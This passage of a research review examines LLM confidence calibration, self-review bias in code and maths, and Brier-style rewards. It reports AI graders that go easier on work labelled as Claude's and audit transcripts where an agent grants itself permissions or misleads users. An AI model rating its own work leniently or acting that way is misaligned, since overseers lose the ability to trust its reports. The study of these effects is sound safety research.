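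Testing one model at several targets would show whether it abstains when it should, without asking it for a probability. But the 2025 paper supports the remedy with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, and doesn't train a model under the new grading. The proof also explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. A model could guess on every question and still accurately report 10% confidence, because ordinary grading ignores reported confidence. Overconfidence needs a further cause, such as a reward model that scores confident answers higher or training that pushes the probability the model assigns to its answer towards 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score for the model's reported confidence to the reward for being right.

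### Why ordinary SFT can still harm calibration

SFT often makes calibration worse, which seems odd if likelihood training rewards matching frequencies. Zhu and colleagues found this effect in LLaMA-7B. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning in a range of open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably didn't contain.

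Differences in the training data and the starting point explain much of the conflict. Under the likelihood argument, a model's confidence should match the training data, but only on questions like those in it. Xie and colleagues trained their model with correct labels on the same seven tasks they used for testing. Their examples of judging included both right and wrong answers, so the model could learn how often answers with certain features were right. Ordinary instruction data contains example answers to varied requests, mostly written by people or other models. It includes few of the model's own mistakes, and it can teach the model to sound fluent and certain without teaching it when certainty is justified. The result in other languages suggests that this manner spreads well beyond the training examples.

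The starting models also differed. Ordinary SFT begins with a base model, which is often well calibrated and has little room to improve, while Xie and colleagues began with a model that was already badly overconfident. Their result is compatible with the earlier ones because SFT can damage good calibration or repair bad calibration, depending on what it teaches the model.

Too much SFT can cause overconfidence even on the right task. Each training question has a single correct answer, so a model that memorises the questions can lower its loss by moving the probability of each correct answer towards 100%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy reached 90%, but calibration was poor. When they added a term that penalised calibration error, accuracy on the exam questions ranged from 60% to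 85% across the four models, and ECE ranged from 0.047 to 0.099.

Label smoothing is a less demanding precaution. It takes a small share of the 100% target for the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all the options, including the correct one. With four options and a share of 10%, the correct one gets 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that this could maintain calibration during SFT but worked much less well in some settings, which they link to the size of the model and of its vocabulary. It also did little to repair calibration in models that had already been through preference training. In the DPO version of Tülu 3, it reduced ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190.

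Xie and colleagues tested their repair on seven tasks, all of which had also supplied training examples, so it remains unclear how well it would work for reviewing code or reports. Xiao, Hou and colleagues did include science questions from outside their training sets. Fine-tuning on the other exams reduced ECE on the science questions from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07, but these questions were also multiple-choice.

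## When the model reviews its own work

Coding agents often check their own changes before anyone else sees them. A model may misjudge its own work for several reasons. Someone may have told it that it is the author, or the work may appear in its own turn of the conversation, which implies authorship. The model may recognise its own style. It may also lack the knowledge it needed to avoid the mistake, in which case it will miss the mistake even if the work is attributed to someone else. A developer can remove a label that identifies the model as the author or start a new conversation, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the developer needs a different reviewer.

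### The same answer in the model's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions. They gave both versions the same plain prompt, an exam question with four options, so any difference must come from the weights. They then tested the post-trained versions again with the chat template.

They measured confidence in four ways. They read the probability of each option's letter directly, and they also proposed each option in turn as the answer and asked for confidence in it by P(True), by a percentage and by the verbal scale. The table gives the average ECE over the six models:

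| | Option probabilities | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, no template | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, template, answer in the model's turn | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, template, answer in the user's turn | Not tested | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Post-training worsened calibration for every method. The template made it slightly worse again on average, although it improved P(True) in three of the six models. But stated percentages were already poorly calibrated in the base models, with an ECE as high as 0.52 in Gemma 3 27B, so post-training only partly explains why they are unreliable.

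Option probabilities look best partly because they can't add up to more than 100%. A model that rates the options one at a time can rate all four as likely. When the answer was in the model's turn, the post-trained models gave the four options percentages that added up to about 315% on average.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that changed where the proposed answer appeared. In one version, the answer was in the model's own turn, and the user then asked how confident it was in "your answer". In the other, the user gave both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer". Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. If the bias came mainly from a tendency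 to please the user, confidence would have been higher when the answer was in the user's message.

The change from "your answer" to "the answer" may explain some of the difference. A larger complication is that the models had not chosen most of the answers presented as their own. When these models chose an answer themselves, they were right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. A model therefore has some reason to trust an answer more when it appears in its own turn, but that reasoning failed in this experiment because three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

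This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appeared on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and exam questions without options. The paper describes the answers in these tests as self-generated, so extra trust in them could have been justified. Average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the model's turn, but ECE was also 0.06 to 0.18 higher, so at least some of the extra confidence was unwarranted.

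### Asking about the answer as if the user had given it

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose fixing this by copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for confidence there. This needs one more request and no training. They say it recovers calibration comparable to that of base models, which is true for the verbal scale and roughly true for stated percentages, but with P(True) the ECE was still twice that of the base models.

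The benefit is probably smaller than the exam test suggests. Three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved ECE. A model that gave every option 25% confidence would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. With the fix, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for stated percentages and 0.181 for the verbal scale, so only the verbal scale did better than a constant 25%, and the difference was slight.

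The researchers don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear how much the fix helps people decide which answers to check. Their plot of individual ratings suggests that it may help. Confidence rose most for a group of wrong answers to which the model gave almost no confidence in the user's turn and up to 60% in its own.

### Patches that the model really wrote

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) measured how well models could tell their own correct patches from their incorrect ones. GPT-5 wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. Patches counted as correct if they passed the projects' tests.

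GPT-5's ratings had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.99 when it rated the patch in the new conversation, compared with 0.92 in its next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. In these conditions, self-review made the model both more lenient and less able to distinguish passing patches from failing ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn. Across other pairs of models, too, ratings were inflated mostly when the rater had written the patch. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable it will be on its own work.

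This seems to conflict with the exam experiment, where position mattered even though the models hadn't chosen most of the answers. One possible explanation is that a patch's style may reveal that the model didn't write it, while a single letter doesn't show who wrote it.

Starting a new conversation won't usually make a model a nearly perfect reviewer. The Claude models that checked Django patches for Shen and colleagues also saw other models' work, yet they accepted many of the wrong patches. But a new conversation is an easy precaution where it is possible. It can't easily be used with OpenAI's confessions, because the model writes its report in the same conversation as the work.

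### Whether self-review misses more defects

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to review insecure code that the models had written. The researchers had proved each fault with Z3, a program that searches for an input satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. In a typical case, a C function reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each without checking that the total number of bytes fits in 32 bits. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the total wraps around to 4, and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers.

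The models recognised 70 of the 89 faulty programs they had written (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 70B caught 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18. So the models seem to have had the knowledge to find most of their own faults. Reminding them to write secure code barely helped them apply that knowledge, reducing the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%.

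However, every program in the review test was vulnerable, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also asked the models to look for security problems, which an ordinary review request might not mention. The models are older ones. The researchers also founded the company whose tool identified the vulnerabilities.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, did measure false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. They were Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini got the critique and one chance to revise. The d′ and threshold values follow from the published counts:

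| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | d′ | Threshold *c* | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (self-review) | 41/48 = 85% | 18/52 = 35% | 1.5 | −0.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27/48 = 56% | 1/52 = 2% | 2.2 | +1.0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2/48 = 4% | 0/52 = 0% | – | – | 52% |

Self-review had the highest detection rate, but largely because Gemini's threshold for rejecting a solution was so low. By the formula, if that threshold had been high enough for Gemini to reject only 2% of the correct solutions, it would have caught about 27% of the wrong ones, half as many as gpt-oss-20b did. This comparison is rough because it depends on a single false rejection by gpt-oss-20b. With two more, that model's d′ would have been 1.7, not far above Gemini's. The provider also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances,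 so the model's rejection rates for both correct and wrong solutions may be too low.

Gemini's review raised accuracy by 6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15), while gpt-oss-20b's raised it by 12 points (p = 0.0005). The two final accuracies did not differ significantly. Gemini's extra detections helped little because they rarely led to the right answer. Of the 41 wrong solutions that Gemini rejected, it corrected 9, left 9 unchanged and replaced 23 with another wrong answer. Gemini corrected 12 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b rejected.

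Gemini rejected 18 correct solutions, but these false alarms did less harm than they could have because it kept its original answer in 15 of the cases. The 3 answers it changed all became wrong. In one, its critique introduced an irrelevant theorem about circles, and Gemini changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. If it had made all 18 answers wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% it had without any review.

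Gemini judged its own work strictly here, whereas GPT-5 judged its own patches leniently. These results don't necessarily conflict, because reviewing in a separate step removes the effect of a model seeing the work in its own turn. Tanveer also didn't have Gemini review anyone else's solutions, and it may reject a third of all correct solutions regardless of who wrote them. The study therefore doesn't show that models are stricter with their own work, but it does show that a high detection rate is a poor reason to choose self-review.

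### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that has the same false belief or gap in knowledge as the author misses the resulting defect. Moving the work to a new conversation can't fix this. Using a model from another developer as the reviewer, as in several of the code-review studies, may help, though different models can also make the same mistakes.

Neither self-review study isolates this effect. Blain and Noiseux didn't give the 89 programs to a second model, so the 19 that went undetected may have been hard for any reviewer. In Tanveer's experiment, the model that wrote the solutions missed 7 wrong ones and gpt-oss-20b missed 21, but comparing these counts reveals little because the two models' thresholds were so far apart. A better test would have several models review one another's work and compare them at the same false-alarm rate. If blind spots matter, each model should miss more defects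 in its own work than other reviewers of similar skill do.

There is some indirect evidence. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation means it had few blind spots on those patches, so most of its errors in self-review came from the way the work was presented. Gemini's failed revisions suggest that it could often tell its solution was wrong but couldn't find the right one, much as the probes of Mistral 7B detected errors that the model couldn't correct. A reviewer with different knowledge might write a more useful critique, although the wrong solutions that only Gemini rejected may have been harder to repair.

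No study here traces shared blind spots to a particular stage of training. Gaps in knowledge presumably come partly from pretraining, and if so, the base model would have many of them too.

### Telling the model who the author is

Claude models grade other Claude models in Anthropic's behavioural audit, so Anthropic has reason to test whether Claude favours work labelled as Claude's. To test Opus 4.8, Anthropic showed it transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told Opus 4.8 in some cases that Claude had produced the transcript and in others that another company's model had, then compared the scores it gave, which ran from 0 to 10.

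In fact, a smaller Claude model that was not among the graders had written all the transcripts, so the test did not measure whether a model could identify its own writing. Anthropic also varied whether it told the grader that the grader was itself Claude, and whether the grader could reason before scoring. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of the four versions. Opus 4.7 had been up to 0.4 points more lenient towards "Claude".

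The bias returned in Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also released with stricter safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that the model scored transcripts about 0.1 points higher when the prompt named Claude as their author, the first clear bias since Opus 4.7. The system card calls this "self-recognition bias", although the model didn't need to recognise its own writing.

An average change of 0.1 points is small, but a few transcripts could have changed much more. For example, the average would rise by 0.1 if one transcript in 50 gained 5 points and the rest stayed the same. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that labels had little effect. When they varied the stated author of insecure patches in a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10.

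GPT-5's ratings became less accurate when its patch was in its own turn, a condition that Anthropic didn't test. A good result on Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence that a model can review its own work fairly. The changes from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that something in training affects how a model responds to the author's name. But these models differ in many ways, and Anthropic didn't test their base versions.

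### Recognising its own style

Researchers have traced the effect of style to post-training more clearly than any other effect. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. They counted how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a person's. The post-trained model did so 57% to 66% of the time on three of four sets of texts, and did no better than chance on the fourth. The base model did no better than chance on any of the four.

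Ackerman and Panickssery think the post-trained model learned its style from seeing its own outputs during post-training. But the base model may have failed because it had trouble with the question, not because it couldn't recognise the text. In a related test with texts of equal length, the post-trained model could barely tell its own writing from that of other chat models, so it may have recognised how AI assistants write in general rather than its own style. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some studies of other models that found recognition above chance and one in which models picked the answer they rated best, regardless of its source.

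In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) avoided the problem of asking models by measuring the entropy of their next-token predictions as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Entropy is low when a model is sure what comes next. All five of the post-trained models they compared had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, reading the same texts, did not have lower entropy on the answers its post-trained version had written. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy) in the largest. A drop of 0.4 nats is like having a third fewer equally likely tokens to choose from.

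The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B show when the effect appears:

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Base | No |
| After SFT | Only when the text is in the model's turn |
| After DPO | In the model's turn, in the user's turn and without a template |
| After RLVR | The same, with a larger difference |

SFT and DPO can both use text the model didn't write, so a model apparently doesn't need to train on its own outputs to become sensitive to them. That counts against Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation, though perhaps not decisively. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the mechanism that lowers entropy is different from the one that produces a model's explicit statement that it didn't write a text.

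Greater certainty about the next word also doesn't necessarily mean a more lenient verdict. The SFT result resembles what Khullar and colleagues found with patches, since both effects were strongest when a model's own work appeared in its own turn. A link is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the checkpoints that best recognise their own text also review it most leniently.

Post-training largely causes the models' general overconfidence, and it could also cause their higher confidence in answers placed in the model's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the swap only on post-trained models, so their results can't show whether it does. A base model has no turns of its own, but researchers could give it a written dialogue, move the answer from one speaker to the other, and repeat the test after each stage of training.

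## Training stated confidence to match accuracy

Several groups have trained models to state a number that matches their chance of being right, mainly by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike copying an answer into the user's message, this training changes the model itself. It also targets confidence that users can read, whereas the SFT that repaired confidence after reinforcement learning worked on token probabilities, which most users never see.

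### A reward for honest confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 point for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, then

expected reward = p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

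The slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence q is 2p − 2q, which is zero when q equals p, the model's true chance of being right. The model therefore gets the highest average reward, p², by stating p. With p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. A reward based only on whether the answer is right would average 0.7 in all three cases.

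Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would lose 0.21 on average. With the point for correctness included, the absurd answer earns 0 and the 70% answer earns an average of 0.49.

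A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it leaves this loophole open. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly rated, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an absurd answer rated as having no chance. A model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by being wrong on purpose. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never remove the problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

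The Brier reward gives a model less incentive to get better at hard questions once it has learned to state low confidence on them. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%.

### What the reward changed

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer and then state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They trained a second copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and tested both models on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions unlike the training data.

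| | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The second row is what a model that always said 100% would produce. The model was right 63% of the time, its ECE was 37%, which is the gap between 63% and 100%, and its confidence carried no information about which answers were right. Ordinary training lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose slightly toward the stated confidence. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose.

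The Brier reward brought overall confidence close to accuracy on HotpotQA and made confidence moderately informative, while reducing accuracy by less than one point. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still poor, but the second model, which was just as large and trained only to rate answers, did slightly worse on them.

The ordinary copy had never had to state a confidence during training, which explains part of the difference between the two copies. The researchers also tested whether the written discussion of uncertainty explained the gain. Asking the ordinary copy for this discussion reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while leaving it out raised the Brier-trained copy's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore seems to matter much more than the prompt.

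An older method, averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, worked just as well for deciding which answers to check on familiar questions. Applied to the ordinary copy on HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the Brier-trained copy's 0.69, despite an ECE of 0.36. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 on unfamiliar questions. A similar experiment on mathematics cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with accuracy almost unchanged, but the separate rating model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

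Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written in expanded form, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence every time would score 0.230, so the training did more than lower every stated confidence. Strongly overconfident errors fell from 88.6% of wrong answers to 3.9%. The paper defines these errors as wrong answers with confidence above 70%, but it also describes a judge that sorted errors while ignoring the stated confidence, so it isn't clear what the percentages measure.

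They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and nothing with it. If the model has a probability p of being right, using the marker raises its expected score when 3.5p is more than 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below 57%. A developer could move this threshold by changing the rewards. After training, a system that used the marker and a small probe to decide when to look something up caught 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training.

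### Whether calibration costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reported in March 2026 that the Brier reward made Qwen3-8B worse at mathematics. The model's accuracy on a 2024 competition was 32.8% after Brier training and about 40% after ordinary GRPO. The proposed explanation is that training for accuracy conflicts with training stated confidence to match accuracy. If a model is overconfident overall but its more confident answers are more often right, one way to lower its average confidence is to give fewer of those answers, which also lowers accuracy.

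This is consistent with the derivation above, which shows what earns the most reward once training has finished. The conflict concerns the training steps before that point.

The remedy rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for how close that confidence is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate across all its attempts at the same question. If the model gets 2 of 8 attempts right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 62.5% for a right attempt (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) and 12.5% for a wrong one (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25).

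Over five mathematics tests, accuracy was 60.8% with separate signals and 56.5% with the Brier reward, while ECE was nearly the same (0.128 and 0.139). The main benefit of separate signals was therefore higher accuracy. But the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, so most of the apparent loss of accuracy from the Brier reward could come from asking for a confidence.

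The proof that the new reward leads to honest confidence assumes a scoring rule like the Brier score, but the training used the plain distance between confidence and target. In the example, a model that can't tell which of its attempts were right should state 25%. But most of its targets are 12.5%, so stating 12.5% keeps the average distance smallest. The method still worked well in the tests, perhaps because the model could often tell its right attempts from its wrong ones.

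Later results cast more doubt on the loss of accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on similar mathematics problems. Average accuracy across eight problem sets was 65.3% with the Brier reward, 64.7% with separate signals and 64.2% with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Any loss seems to depend on details of the training rather than on the reward itself.

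### Models that rarely state low confidence

In work on a different problem, Wang and colleagues found that three open models, before any confidence training, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens what a model already does, so confidence levels it almost never states get almost no training.

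For a given state of the model, the push towards stating a particular number is

(how often the model states it) × (its average reward − the average reward overall)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.45 for stating 95% confidence and 0.25 for stating 50%. The strength of the push towards 50% is how often the model states 50%, multiplied by how far the penalty for doing so falls below the model's average penalty. If the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 50% in the other, the push is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If it stated each equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, about 25 times as strong.

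After training with the Brier reward, the model's confidence still fell less than its accuracy on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To address this, the researchers added a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each answer with a target, the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0 if wrong). Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 100%, they drew equal numbers of examples for every target value so that the model would learn to state all of them. They trained the model on the confidence in every example but on the reasoning only when the answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate its own mistakes.

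| | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other questions: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% / 0.344 / 0.719 | 45.4% / 0.469 / 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% / 0.315 / 0.732 | 43.9% / 0.515 / 0.642 |
| SFT on confidence only | 58.5% / 0.142 / 0.799 | 46.4% / 0.255 / 0.612 |
| Brier reward only | 65.3% / 0.145 / 0.824 | 44.0% / 0.312 / 0.694 |
| SFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% / 0.086 / 0.863 | 45.7% / 0.182 / 0.713 |

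The combination did best on every measure of confidence, and the extra stage also helped four other kinds of confidence training. All the training used mathematics problems, so the right-hand column shows how much carried over to trivia, reading and general reasoning. On those tasks, SFT alone brought the level of confidence closer to accuracy but made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, while reinforcement learning improved both.

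The extra stage improved calibration much less when the model could choose only between "low", "medium" and "high" than when it gave percentages. With the three labels, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.177 to 0.159. Code reviewers that express confidence through a few labels might therefore gain less from this kind of training.

### What the model encodes and what it states

Training a model to state its confidence is easier if the model already has internal information about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for that information in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right, then fitted a probe to predict this success rate from the model's internal activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output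 correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence.

The researchers fitted another probe to the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. Each probe gives a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine between this direction and the earlier probe's was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. The researchers conclude that a model encodes its likelihood of being right and the confidence it will state in almost unrelated ways, so miscalibration comes from failing to use information that the model already contains.

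A cosine near 0 is only limited evidence that the two signals are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, and two probes can point in different directions and still give correlated outputs. A different measure, which compared the average activations for high and low values, gave a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. The relationship between the two signals therefore depends on the prompt and the measurement method.

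The negative figure comes from models with no calibration training, so it doesn't necessarily count against asking for an answer and a confidence together, as the Brier training does. The Brier results show that a trained model can give both in one reply.

Miao and Ungar also changed the stated confidence by adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model wrote its rating. On mathematics problems, this let them set the average confidence of the base Llama 3.1 8B anywhere from 18% to 86%. Vectors from base models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training had not removed the direction these vectors use. They then let the model solve each problem in one run, read the probe's estimate of its accuracy, and steered the stated confidence to match in a separate run. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. A developer with access to the activations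 could also show users the probe's estimate.

Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this view. Before training, their model's right and wrong answers alike led to high numbers in the last layers. Afterwards, many wrong answers led to low numbers, while the model's representations otherwise changed little. Confidence training appears to improve how a model expresses a signal it already had. Probes of Mistral 7B also fit this view, since they still detected confident errors after DPO.

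Miao and Ungar's probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, so it estimated how likely the model was to get a question right. That estimate is not specific enough for a reviewer, who has to judge whether a particular answer is right.

### Whether it would work for reviewers

The Brier training, its April version, the SFT stage and the steering method were tested only on questions with known answers, including mathematics problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also covered code generation. None of these studies trained a model to find defects in someone else's work.

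The derivation applies to a verdict on a patch as well as to an answer, but it doesn't make a reviewer catch more defects. Suppose 10% of patches are defective and the reviewer can't tell which. If it passes every patch with 90% confidence, it earns 0.81 points per patch on average and has an ECE of zero, but it detects no defects. It would be more useful to train the reviewer to state the probability that a patch is defective and let the team choose the threshold for acting on it, as in the cost rule that OpenAI's researchers use.

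Another problem is that training on an incomplete list of defects would teach a reviewer to understate its confidence. Suppose that 90% of a reviewer's comments are right, but the list contains only two-thirds of the defects that those correct comments describe. Training would count only 60% of the comments as right, and the reviewer would learn to state 60% confidence. Mathematics problems with checked answers mostly avoid this problem.

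The code generation results are the closest test of this training for review work, since a model that rates its own program is judging code. On a set of recent programming problems, the Brier reward reduced ECE from 0.393 to 0.231 but also reduced accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7%. With separate training signals, ECE was 0.223 and accuracy was 31.4%. Stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, so a team could not treat it as the probability that the code was correct.

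### Confidence in individual lines

A single confidence score for a whole program doesn't show a programmer which lines to check. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimated the chance that each line would need changing. They had GPT-4o write programs, ran hidden tests on them, and asked stronger models for the smallest patch that would make each failing program pass. They counted the lines that the patch changed as defective.

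They measured success by how much an estimate improved on the Brier score of always stating the average rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the average rate)

An estimate scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than the average. The table shows results for GPT-4o's lines before and after the researchers rescaled the confidence values by fitting a simple curve from confidence to the observed rate.

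| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE before / after | Skill before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.01 | −0.34 / 0.03 |
| A model's stated rating of each line | 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.11 | −0.18 / 0.17 |
| Probe of a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.19 |

After rescaling, token probabilities had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but almost no skill, because rescaling gave nearly every line about the same confidence. The probe did best, although it used the activations of a model far smaller than GPT-4o. Reviewing another model's code evidently doesn't require access to the internals of the model that wrote it.

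The probe did much worse on unfamiliar code. When trained on three sets of problems and tested on functions from real GitHub projects, it had a skill of 0.06, or 0.08 after rescaling. The probe may have reached the higher figure in the table partly by recognising which set a line came from, since GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one set and only 24% of those from real projects.

### Rescaling and confident errors

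When a model edits existing code, the probability of its least likely token may be the best measure of its confidence. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models on fixing bugs, fixing vulnerabilities and making changes that a human reviewer requested. Most of the tokens in a revised function are copied or obvious, so averaging over all of them hides the few that matter. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is still 0.98, while the minimum is 0.30.

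After rescaling, averaging token probabilities over the whole revision often gave every bug fix nearly the same confidence. Using the lowest token probability instead spread the fixes over 5 to 9 of the ten confidence bins and usually gave a better (lower) Brier score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Brier score was 0.16 with the minimum and 0.21 with the average.

The minimum was much less useful for judging whether a vulnerability fix would pass a security checker. CodeLlama 7B's fixes passed 40.2% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had stated 40.2% confidence for every fix. On changes reviewers had requested, expected calibration error (ECE) often stayed between 0.14 and 0.26 even after rescaling. Lin and colleagues reduced calibration errors further by fitting separate curves to groups of similar examples, with the largest gains on these changes.

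Rathnasuriya and Yang provide the clearest evidence about verdicts on existing code. They tested models fine-tuned to classify functions by whether they had defects or vulnerabilities. As with Reviewer A, rescaling confidence with a curve that always rises keeps the predictions in the same order, so the same confident errors go uncaught.

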